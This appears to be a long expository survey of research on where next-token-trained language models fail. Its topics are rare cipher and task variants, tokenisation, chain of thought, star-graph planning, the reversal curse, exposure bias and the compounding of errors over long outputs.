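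The other pairs of tasks gave these results for GPT-4:

| Common version | Accuracy | Rarer version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Compute (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | Compute (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% | Sort in descending order | 80% |

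The first formula in the second row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last row is a useful control because it makes it less likely that GPT-4 simply has difficulty doing things backwards. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 had almost no trouble switching between ascending and descending order.

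Frequency in web text does not fully explain the results, however. Rot-13 is much more common in C4 than shifts of 1 and 3, yet GPT-4 did better on those two. McCoy and colleagues suggest that C4 may not match GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published. That is plausible, but when nobody outside the company can count the frequencies, it is easy to explain away results that don't fit a theory based on them.

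#### Likely and unlikely inputs

The probability of the input had a weaker effect, as the researchers had predicted. When GPT-4 encoded ordinary sentences into rot-13, it got 21 per cent right, compared with 11 per cent for shuffled ones. Input probability had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4's accuracy in word reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. In counting, higher input probability slightly improved accuracy for words, as expected, but slightly reduced it for letters.

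An unlikely input should reduce accuracy only when the model needs to have seen that particular input before. Birthdays are an extreme case, because no rule leads from a name to a date. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99 per cent of the most-mentioned public figures and 23 per cent of the least-mentioned. This connects the effect to the separate problem of invented facts.

Encoding and decoding in rot-13 are the same operation, because shifting each letter by 13 places twice restores the original text. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences and encoded only 21 per cent. Decoding turns gibberish into English, whereas encoding requires the model to write the gibberish.

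### How tokens hide letters

Many of these tasks involve individual letters, which a language model does not receive directly. Suppose its vocabulary splits "stopped" into "stop" and "ped", stored as entries 4,102 and 977. The model receives those two numbers, and nothing in them shows that the word contains two p's. To count the p's, it has to use what it learned from its training text about how each token is spelled, then add up the results. A system that takes letters as input can skip the first step. Counting a row of identical letters is also awkward, because one token may stand for several of them.

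A change that looks trivial to a person can also alter the tokens completely. A typo may split a familiar word into pieces that rarely appear together in the training data. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply three-digit numbers written in several ways. It got 46 per cent right with digits, 39 per cent with lowercase words and 17 per cent with words in alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". McCoy and colleagues treat this as sensitivity to wording, but unfamiliar tokens may be part of the cause.

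Developers choose how to split text into tokens, and they can train a next-token predictor on single letters. A spelling failure is therefore not in itself evidence against next-token prediction. Tokenisation could even be a rival explanation for the results above, if GPT-4 failed at ciphers only because its input was not split into letters.

The evidence is mostly against the idea that the models fail because tokens hide the letters in words. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 words that each formed a single token, and GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8 per cent. The models therefore had the spelling information, although McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that it may be less accessible to them than if the letters were in the input. More importantly, reversing the order of words requires no knowledge of letters, yet accuracy on that task still fell from 97 to 53 per cent.

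Ku and colleagues found that GPT-4 counted letters correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29. They attribute the gap to 30 being more common in text. Tokenisation may make the count uncertain, and the prior then favours the more common number. The pattern also appears in word counts, where GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in text (0.84) than with its size (0.70).

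### Chain of thought

McCoy and colleagues mostly asked language models for an immediate answer, which puts the models at a disadvantage. A chain of thought should help, because each correct intermediate step adds evidence for the right output. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, measured how much it helps with shift ciphers. They used seven-letter strings, each exactly two tokens long, that ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 decoded none of the strings for most shift sizes. When it wrote out the decoded letters one by one before answering, its average accuracy rose to 32 per cent.

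GPT-4 did almost perfectly on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could carry out the procedure but did not do so reliably on letters. The number version requires no knowledge of the alphabet, and its answers are not words, so the comparison does not show which of these two differences mattered more.

The written steps give more direct evidence of the prior. If the steps yield S, T, A and Z, the answer should be "STAZ", but a model drawn to likely text may write "STAY". Prabhakar and colleagues compared GPT-4's steps with its final answers on 100 strings of each type:

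| Strings | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 4, common words | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Shift of 4, nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Shift of 13, common words | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Shift of 13, nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

With nonsense strings and a shift of 4, GPT-4 worked out every letter correctly 21 times but then gave a different answer in 14 of those cases. With common words, the same tendency often produced the right answer after incorrect steps. For a shift of 13, GPT-4 got the steps right 16 times in each group, but its final answer was right for 70 common words and only 26 nonsense strings. This comparison isolates the effect of a likely answer better than overall accuracy can.

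GPT-4 also repaired more chains for rot-13 than for the shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it had memorised some rot-13 text and could go straight from the input to the answer. They also found signs of calculation. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25. This pattern would be expected if the model decoded each letter in several small steps, could count in either direction, and could make an error at any step. Accuracy jumped at 13, which requires the most steps but is also the most common shift. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, leading 2024 models from Anthropic and Meta, showed similar trends.

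The chain helped only when it contained the actual letters. When the researchers told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, it did about as badly as with no chain.

### Models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, so next-token prediction was only one of the major influences on how it reasoned. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues tested it on some of the earlier tasks. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers was 47 per cent on the least likely outputs and 92 per cent on the most likely ones. Both figures are far better than GPT-4's 13 and 51 per cent, but the 45-point gap between them is no smaller than GPT-4's 38-point gap.

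Performance improved much more on rare versions of tasks. On the original test sets, o1-preview did about as well on the rare version as on the common one in all five pairs. It formed 100 per cent of first-letter acronyms and 99.9 per cent of second-letter acronyms correctly, while GPT-4 had formed only 3 per cent of the second-letter ones correctly. This is the strongest evidence that a weakness seen in 2023 was not a permanent limit of language models.

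But scores this close to 100 per cent cannot show a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that the first letter was no help, o1-preview was substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. For the ciphers, they used the unlikely sentences that brought back the gap between shifts of 12 and 13.

The length of the chain of thought is another measure of difficulty. OpenAI hid the chain from users but reported its length in tokens. On all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more for rare ciphers and second-letter acronyms than for their common counterparts, even though accuracy was nearly the same. For the other three pairs of common and rare tasks, the token counts hardly differed. A longer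 chain may therefore make up for weaker ability on a task, but it takes more time and computing.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the prior could still affect answers. It may affect each token as the model writes its chain of thought, as it did in GPT-4, or it may affect which of several possible chains the model chooses, if the model treats a familiar-looking answer as more plausible. They could not tell which, because the chains were hidden.

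These scores are out of date, since o1-preview dates from September 2024 and current models are much more capable. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) provides more recent but indirect evidence. Cheng and colleagues gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. A random string gives no reason to prefer one shift over another, so any preference must come from the model. All three models had clear preferences, which differed from model to model. Google's Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one small shift, which Cheng and colleagues think may reflect the fame of Caesar's cipher, a shift of 3. Llama 3.2 3B spread its preferences more widely. The experiment shows that models released in 2024 and 2025 still have uneven priors about ciphers, but it did not measure whether those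 priors lead to wrong answers, and results for such small models are weak evidence about the largest ones.

### Objections

GPT-4 might have done better in the 2023 experiments with better prompts, so the 13 per cent figure doesn't establish the limit of its ability. That possibility alone doesn't undermine the comparison between easier and harder cases. The models decoded ciphers more accurately when McCoy and colleagues let them reason step by step, but they still did better on rot-13 and on likely sentences.

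The ceiling effect is harder to assess. A score near 100 per cent may hide a weakness, and harder versions of the tasks did uncover some. But if researchers can keep raising the difficulty until a gap appears, no model's results could refute the theory. Bayes' rule gives a more testable prediction, that the gap should shrink as a model approaches exact computation. The results on rare task versions fit this. An engineer whose task lies well below the ceiling can reasonably ignore the effect on accuracy.

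People have similar biases. Many readers take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues expect that people would also read "owl" as "own" in their cipher test. Ku and colleagues note that both people and language models are more likely to accept a logical argument as valid if its conclusion is believable. The bias is often useful, and readers rely on it to correct typos. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people can set it aside more easily than models can in a mechanical task, but they did not test any people, so their results do not establish this difference.

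Attributing the errors to next-token prediction is a more serious difficulty, because the experiments compared finished products rather than models that differed only in their training objective. Almost any learner does better on tasks it has practised more, so the gap between common and rare ciphers would not be surprising in a system trained another way. The pull towards likely outputs is more characteristic of next-token prediction, because training gives the model a detailed prior over text and the model uses the same probabilities to write its answers. But a speech recogniser that combines sounds with a model of likely sentences could make the same kind of mistake. The effect therefore belongs to systems that weigh uncertain evidence against a learned prior, and next-token predictors are an important case.

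Code tools can avoid the problem. A two-line program shifts letters exactly, whatever they spell, so under Bayes' rule every wrong decoding has a likelihood of zero. McCoy and colleagues mention running Python code as a possible remedy but did not test it. The model would still have to write the right program and copy the result without "correcting" it, and Prabhakar and colleagues' table shows GPT-4 failing at similar copying. It would also have to recognise when it needs the tool. In an informal trial in 2023, McCoy and colleagues collected fifteen wrong answers from GPT-4 on counting, word swapping and a rare cipher, and each time they asked, it rated the question's difficulty as 1 on a scale of 1 to 10.

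## Plans and reversed facts that next-token training fails to teach

The cipher failures came from tasks and answers that were rare in the training text. Next-token training can also fail on problems drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and on facts that appear many times in the training text. In both cases, the loss trains the model to predict each token from the text before it, but the model needs to learn a link from later text to earlier text.

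Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, distinguish two criticisms that people often conflate. The first is that a trained model's errors can lead to more errors as it writes. The second is that teacher forcing, which always shows the model the correct preceding text during training, may stop it from learning to predict the next token accurately. If so, checking and backtracking after training can't recover a plan the model never learned.

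### A choice at the first step

Their test is a puzzle on a star-shaped graph, in which several branches lead out from one starting point. Each point has a random number as its label. Here is an invented example with five branches:

- 17 → 42 → 8 → 63 → 5
- 17 → 90 → 31 → 77 → 12
- 17 → 26 → 54 → 3 → 88
- 17 → 71 → 19 → 60 → 34
- 17 → 48 → 95 → 22 → 69

The model's prompt lists the 20 links, such as "54 3" and "17 90", in random order rather than branch by branch, then gives the start and a goal at the end of one branch. If the goal is 88, the model should write 17, 26, 54, 3, 88. The easy method is to work backwards from 88, because only one link leads into each point.

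Teacher forcing turns this answer into four separate predictions:

| Correct answer so far | Next token | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 26 | Tracing the branch back from 88 |
| 17, 26 | 54 | Finding the link that starts at 26 |
| 17, 26, 54 | 3 | Finding the link that starts at 54 |
| 17, 26, 54, 3 | 88 | Finding the link that starts at 3 |

A single lookup in the list solves the last three rows. Once the model has learned that lookup, its loss on those tokens is close to zero, so they add almost no training signal. It still has to learn which branch to choose first. If it spreads its probability evenly over the five branches, its loss there is ln 5, or about 1.61. When it then writes an answer by itself, it picks a branch at random, follows it perfectly to the end, and is right 20 per cent of the time.

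Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Unlike the skin-lesion classifiers' shortcut, which used a misleading feature of the picture, this one uses part of the correct answer, which the model has only during training. Training on more examples doesn't remove the shortcut, because it works on every one of them.

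The first choice is hard to learn on its own because the model gets no credit for a partly correct method. To get from 88 back to 26, it has to chain three backward lookups, and a mistake in any of them leads to the wrong point. If it had ten candidate operations for each step, only one of the 1,000 combinations would do better than chance, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the branch. The model could have learned the intermediate steps from the tokens 54 and 3 if it had not already found an easier way to predict them.

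### Results on the star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. GPT-Mini and GPT-2 Large are Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, while Mamba has a recurrent design. GPT-2 Large had already been trained on ordinary text, and the other two started from scratch. The table gives the percentage of paths each model got right on graphs with five branches.

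| Training | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token prediction | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Without the correct prefix | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer written backwards | 100 | 99.6 | 99.1 |

Under ordinary training, all three models did no better than guessing. They scored about 49 per cent on graphs with two branches and 8 to 10 per cent on graphs with ten. When the researchers placed them on a random branch of the five-branch graph, they followed it to its end at least 99.5 per cent of the time, as the lookup explanation predicts.

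For the second row, the researchers replaced the correct answer in the model's input with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. GPT-2 Large rose from 19.4 to 99.0 per cent. Because the network and the graphs were the same, this is strong evidence that the correct prefix caused its earlier failure. It also learned the later points on the path first, which is consistent with working backwards from the goal. But this kind of training is hard, and in most cases the two models that started from scratch could not fit even their training data.

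The third row still uses ordinary next-token prediction, but reversing the answer makes every step a simple lookup. The objective therefore causes the failure only in combination with the order of the text. Removing the lookup tokens from the task does not help. GPT-2 Large got 18.9 per cent right when trained on the first choice alone, so it has to be trained to predict the later points without receiving them as input.

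In three-digit addition, models trained without the correct prefix also needed fewer examples than models trained the ordinary way, and writing the digits of the sum in reverse order reduced the number further. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that fiction poses a similar problem, since an author may decide on a plot twist before writing the scenes that lead to it. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that the failure may not extend to ordinary text or to much larger models.

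### Is planning the problem?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes that the puzzle reveals a general weakness in planning. He first confirmed the failure with an unlimited supply of fresh graphs, then found several small changes that made the task learnable. In one, the goal during training could be any point on the right branch, not just its end. Some training problems then required only a short search, and the model could build up to longer ones. The lookup was still available, so its availability alone cannot be what prevents learning. Mixing branches of different lengths worked for a similar reason.

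Frydenlund concludes that the original puzzle is hard because it has no easier versions to learn from. As further evidence, he had models match the first point of every branch with its last before they answered. Matching them requires no choice between branches, yet only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. The difficulty seems to be in tracing a branch from one end to the other rather than in choosing one.

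He shows that next-token prediction can teach this kind of search. His results are less reassuring about larger problems, since all his methods failed as the graphs grew, and his graphs had at most five branches. With a fixed training set and the other original settings, varying the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs. He also supplied easier problems, which ordinary text may not do. The comparison on GPT-2 Large still shows that, with the same graphs, changing the objective can raise accuracy from the level of guessing to nearly perfect.

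Training a model to predict several tokens at once does not reliably fix the problem. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) tested small Transformers on the graph with five branches. Only the model that also learned the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy, while models with extra outputs for four future tokens failed. The training data also matter. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found lower scores for some multi-token methods than earlier papers had, and attributes this to training on the original 200,000 fixed examples instead of generating new graphs for every batch, as those papers did.

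### Tasks with many right answers

Writing the answer backwards works only if some order makes every step easy. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces four tasks that each have many right answers, and three of them have no such order. In one of these three, the model has to produce triangles from a network of links it has memorised, and no corner naturally comes first.

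In the fourth task, the model learns from examples that name two children of the same parent and then the parent, and it has to produce new examples. The researchers compare this to a pun: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline first, even though it comes last. A next-token model can easily predict the parent once it has read both children, so it learns to predict the second child directly from the first. With 100 parents of 50 children each, there are 245,000 ordered pairs of siblings to learn, but only 5,000 links between parent and child.

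Nagarajan and colleagues scored each model by the share of its outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Adding training in which the model did not see the correct prefix raised the score of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks. A diffusion language model scored up to five times as high as a next-token Transformer of similar size. Diffusion models start from fully masked text and fill it in over several steps. In almost all settings, the next-token models lost points mainly by repeating their training examples.

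The researchers describe this as inefficient learning rather than complete failure, and expect the gap to narrow with more data. Small Transformers gained little or nothing from training without the correct prefix. On news articles, larger models with the new training wrote only slightly more varied summaries at the same quality, and not on every dataset. The study did not cover reinforcement learning or chains of thought, and it leaves open whether large models trained on varied text learn to plan anyway.

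### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also learn a fact but be unable to use it in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) further trained GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each worded in 30 ways, then asked about the facts in new wordings.

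| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When given a description, GPT-3 assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one, so the failure was not limited to the answers it produced. The training data also contained facts about other people in both orders, which could have taught the model that such statements are reversible, but this did not help. Trying models of different sizes did not help either, and a smaller GPT-3 still scored zero when tested in the reverse order after training on a much larger dataset.

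The researchers then tested GPT-4 on real facts. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named the right parent 79 per cent of the time. This produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they asked it to name each parent's child, it named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33 per cent of the pairs. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

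This second experiment is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appeared in each order in GPT-4's training data. Celebrities' parents are often obscure, which may explain some of the errors, since GPT-4 also did much worse on the birthdays of people whom the web seldom mentions. Its training to protect privacy may also have made it refuse some questions. Llama-1 models without such training showed the same imbalance, so refusals are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The experiment with invented facts avoids these problems because the researchers controlled every example.

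The models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. Given three worked examples as well, GPT-3 models of four sizes did so correctly 96.7 to 100 per cent of the time. The failure therefore affects facts stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that looks up a document and places it in the prompt can avoid the problem for any fact in that document.

### Why one direction does not teach the other

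A toy model shows why the reverse direction need not improve. Suppose that it stores a separate score s(A→B) for each name A and description B, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(B | A) = exp s(A→B) / sum of exp s(A→X) over all descriptions X

Training on "A is B" minimises −log P(B | A), which raises s(A→B), the score for B after A, and lowers the scores of other descriptions after A. The answer to the reverse question depends on s(B→A), which does not appear in the formula, so training leaves it unchanged. If there are 30 people and all scores start equal, P(B | A) can rise from 1/30 to almost 1 while P(A | B) stays at 1/30.

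Real networks share weights between facts, so a weight change that teaches one direction of a fact could in principle help with the other. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may add information about B to the network's representation of A, without adding information about A to its representation of B. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) derives the same asymmetry for a simplified one-layer Transformer and reports the failure in experiments on small Transformers with different numbers of layers and vocabulary sizes. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training in one direction leaves the weights for the other at zero.

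Bayes' rule gives the missing probability as P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B). A program could use this rule to recover the director's name from the forward facts by trying all 30 names and picking the one that makes the description most likely. A model that writes one token at a time does not normally run such a search.

### Changing the objective

If next-token prediction causes the reversal curse, another objective should remove it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, answered about 80 per cent of reversed questions about invented people, while Llama answered none. The two models also had different training data, so the objective may not explain the whole gap. A new training method raised Llama's score by about 70 points, which is better evidence because it compares results from the same model.

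Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, still used next-token prediction but trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, leaving names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same amount of computing, the models did far better on reversed questions. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, found that recall remained unreliable when they reversed tokens, used larger models, or simply let the network read in both directions. Training objectives that do not depend on the order of tokens worked better. Golovneva and colleagues may have got better results from reversed text because they kept names intact.

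The most informative comparison is in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), which trained small models from scratch on about 40,000 short statements. The training data included most facts in both directions but left out the reverse of 200. Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero on those 200 reversals. Models trained with masked language modelling, which fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, scored 100 per cent.

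A third model kept next-token prediction and still scored 99.5 per cent. In its training text, some statements followed a copy of themselves with certain tokens hidden. When the copy hid the name, the model had to predict it with the description already in context. When the researchers never hid the name, accuracy fell to zero under both this method and masked language modelling. A new objective is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. The model must be trained to predict the name from the description, and ordinary next-token training on "A is B" never does this.

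The results on pretrained models were weaker. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model from 2025, still scored near zero on reversed facts after ordinary next-token training. Training with the hidden-token copies raised its scores to 16.7 per cent on nonsense words and 45.0 per cent on invented celebrities. BERT-Large, a much smaller model trained by masked language modelling, scored 60.2 and 86.4 per cent, but it also differs from Gemma in design and pretraining.

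Filling in blanks leaves one step unexplained. Hiding the name in "A is B" teaches a model to recover A from a description on its right, whereas the reversed question puts the description on the left. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, analyse this step in a one-layer diffusion model. The support that B gives to the answer A is a product:

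support = attention to B × stored link from B to A

In their model, position affects attention but not the stored link. Training with B on the right strengthens the link, and the model can use it when B is on the left, provided its attention to B is still strong enough. Larger diffusion models showed patterns consistent with this account. The advantage of diffusion models thus depends partly on how the network handles position, as well as on the training objective.

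A model that answers in both directions may still not have learned a single two-way fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared their successful models' internal activity on a statement and its reverse, and found the two far apart. A simple classifier could not detect a consistent change from one to the other. They interpret this as a sign that the models store the two directions as separate memories, though their test would have missed a more complex connection.

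## How errors accumulate when a model reads its own output

The failures on star graphs and reversed facts arise in training. A model that has learned its task well can still go wrong when it generates text, because teacher forcing trained it to continue correct text and it now has to continue its own output, including its mistakes. The training data may contain few examples of how to continue after such mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

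Suppose a model adds up a list of prices and writes a subtotal of 47 where the right one is 48. If it continues from 47, every later subtotal will be off by one, even if it makes no other mistakes. It may also make more mistakes, since a text with one wrong sum is more likely to contain another. Or it may go back and correct the 47. Its chances of getting a long list right depend on which of these happens most often.

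Perplexity, the usual training score, is the exponential of a model's average loss per token. It measures how well the model continues correct text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) found that errors accumulated when the language models of the time wrote text, that this accumulation made the text worse, and that perplexity did not capture it.

### The bound from imitation learning

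Robotics researchers have studied the same problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. If a program learns to steer from a good driver's laps, almost all of its training examples come from the middle of the track. Once it drifts towards the edge, it is outside its training distribution and likely to steer badly again.

Suppose the program errs in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, and the task has T steps. A 2010 theorem by Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell limits the extra mistakes to at most T²ε. The program makes about Tε mistakes along the expert's path, and each can spoil up to T later steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that in some problems the number of extra mistakes does grow with the square of T.

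Errors can accumulate even in a very simple learner. Its task is to keep repeating one of two symbols, which it does by copying only the previous symbol, with an average of one mistake in 1,000 steps. If it is always given the correct previous symbol, as in teacher forcing, it averages 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps. If it reads its own output, a mistake persists until a second mistake reverses it. By a formula that Ross and colleagues quote, it then writes an average of 4.7 wrong symbols in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000, so a sequence ten times as long has about 60 times as many wrong symbols.

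Ross and colleagues' remedy is to let the learner act, ask the expert what he would have done in each situation the learner reached, add those answers to the training data, and repeat. The number of extra mistakes then grows roughly as uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner reaches and u is the most extra mistakes one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and mistakes grow in proportion to T. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and mistakes grow quadratically again.

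One test of the method used a racing game with a track that floats in space. When trained only on an expert's laps, the program kept falling off no matter how many laps it learned from, because they were all so similar. After 15 rounds of training with the new method, it never fell off. The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy rose from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. In that task, the only input that came from the program's own output was the previous letter.

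A language model trained only on next-token prediction, like the program that saw only the expert's laps, gets no training on what follows its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning changes this by scoring the model's own output, including whatever the model wrote after a mistake. Exposure bias should therefore be weaker in reasoning models, which are trained this way, though a reward for the final answer is a much vaguer signal than an expert's correction at every step.

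### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun gave the best-known version of the argument in 2023, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
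| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are equally likely at every token, that they are independent, and that any one of them makes the whole output wrong. The argument also applies to any system that takes many steps without correcting itself, whereas a perfect next-token predictor would have an error rate e of zero.

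*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption that every token is equally likely to be wrong. It argues that errors cluster on a few key tokens, while grammar and context make the rest nearly certain. Clustering alone does not make the whole answer more likely to be correct. If 20 of 1,000 tokens each have a 1 per cent error rate and the rest have none, the answer is correct 82 per cent of the time, the same as if that risk were spread evenly over all 1,000. The objection works only if key tokens become rarer as a text gets longer, as the paper assumes. If the next 1,000 tokens include only five key tokens, the chance of a correct answer falls to 78 per cent, whereas another 20 would reduce it to 67 per cent. Such thinning is plausible in an essay that elaborates one idea, but much less plausible in a long calculation, where every digit matters.

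The assumption that errors are fatal is the weakest of the three for current models. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes it in a theory of how output degrades, requiring that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That suits a bank transfer, which the bank may be unable to recall, but not a chain of thought, in which a model can detect a mistake and start again. If a model makes one error per 1,000 tokens but corrects 99 of every 100 errors, only one error per 100,000 tokens remains, and its chance of producing 10,000 tokens with no uncorrected errors rises from 0.005 per cent to 90 per cent. Voting among several attempts at each step can also lower the error rate.

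But self-correction helps only if the model's revisions are good. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a prompt to reconsider can make a model change a right answer to a wrong one. Some tests of self-correction also use the true answers to decide when the model should stop revising, information it would not have in real use.

### New errors after old ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors are independent, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn the model receives a word and must add its number to a running total, without a chain of thought. All but the smallest models in two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best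 of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of having made no mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, its chance would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

The models also made new mistakes on a larger share of turns as the task went on. The researchers checked each turn against the model's own previous total, so a wrong total carried forward did not count as a second mistake.

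Accuracy could fall over many turns because the text was getting longer or because it contained errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that had a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose. Length alone had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They explain it by the models' tendency to produce likely text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

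Qwen3 reasoning models, run in thinking mode, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The software also deleted their earlier reasoning, so they worked on each turn afresh, and their chains of thought did not refer back to earlier answers. Both of these may have helped too. Prompting ordinary models to write a chain of thought did not remove the effect. Thinking mode clearly removed it in this experiment, but the evidence comes from a single family of models.

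Two remedies that need less computation had mixed results. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this doesn't work for tasks that depend on older information. Asking the model to recheck its previous total helped Gemma 3 until the extra text filled the space available for its input. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it.

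The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single answer with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models failed beyond six. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and fatal, that would mean about one error in 9,750 steps. Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from LeCun's formula, which they solve for the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s when its accuracy per step is p:

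H = ln s / ln p

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 per cent extends that to 693 steps. A gain that looks trivial on a short test can therefore make a task ten times as long feasible. Models that fail on long puzzles may often know the plan but make mistakes in carrying it out.

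Running sums are artificial, so the researchers also read records of agents failing three more realistic tests. They judged that 20, 33 and 48 per cent of the failures resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating the same useless search. They acknowledge that which steps count as correct in such tasks is a matter of opinion.

In real work, carrying a wrong result forward may matter more than a rising error rate. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) examined long data-analysis sessions and found that 52 to 69 per cent of wrong turns, depending on the model, came from trouble with earlier material. In the largest group of these, the current step was correct but relied on a wrong earlier result. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) planted a false fact in a model's description of a simulated world. The fact persisted when the model used each predicted state as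 input for the next prediction, but its effect faded when the model used structured reasoning without feeding its predictions back in.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) scored the parts of each step separately. As the task went on, the model made more frequent errors in recognising repeated records, mostly those it had seen long before, while its error rate in processing the current record stayed roughly level. It made no errors with a running counter as long as its earlier responses contained the current value. When the task was repeatedly disrupted, reminding the model of the exact value before each message also kept the counter free of errors. An ordinary program can supply this reminder if it can track the value itself.

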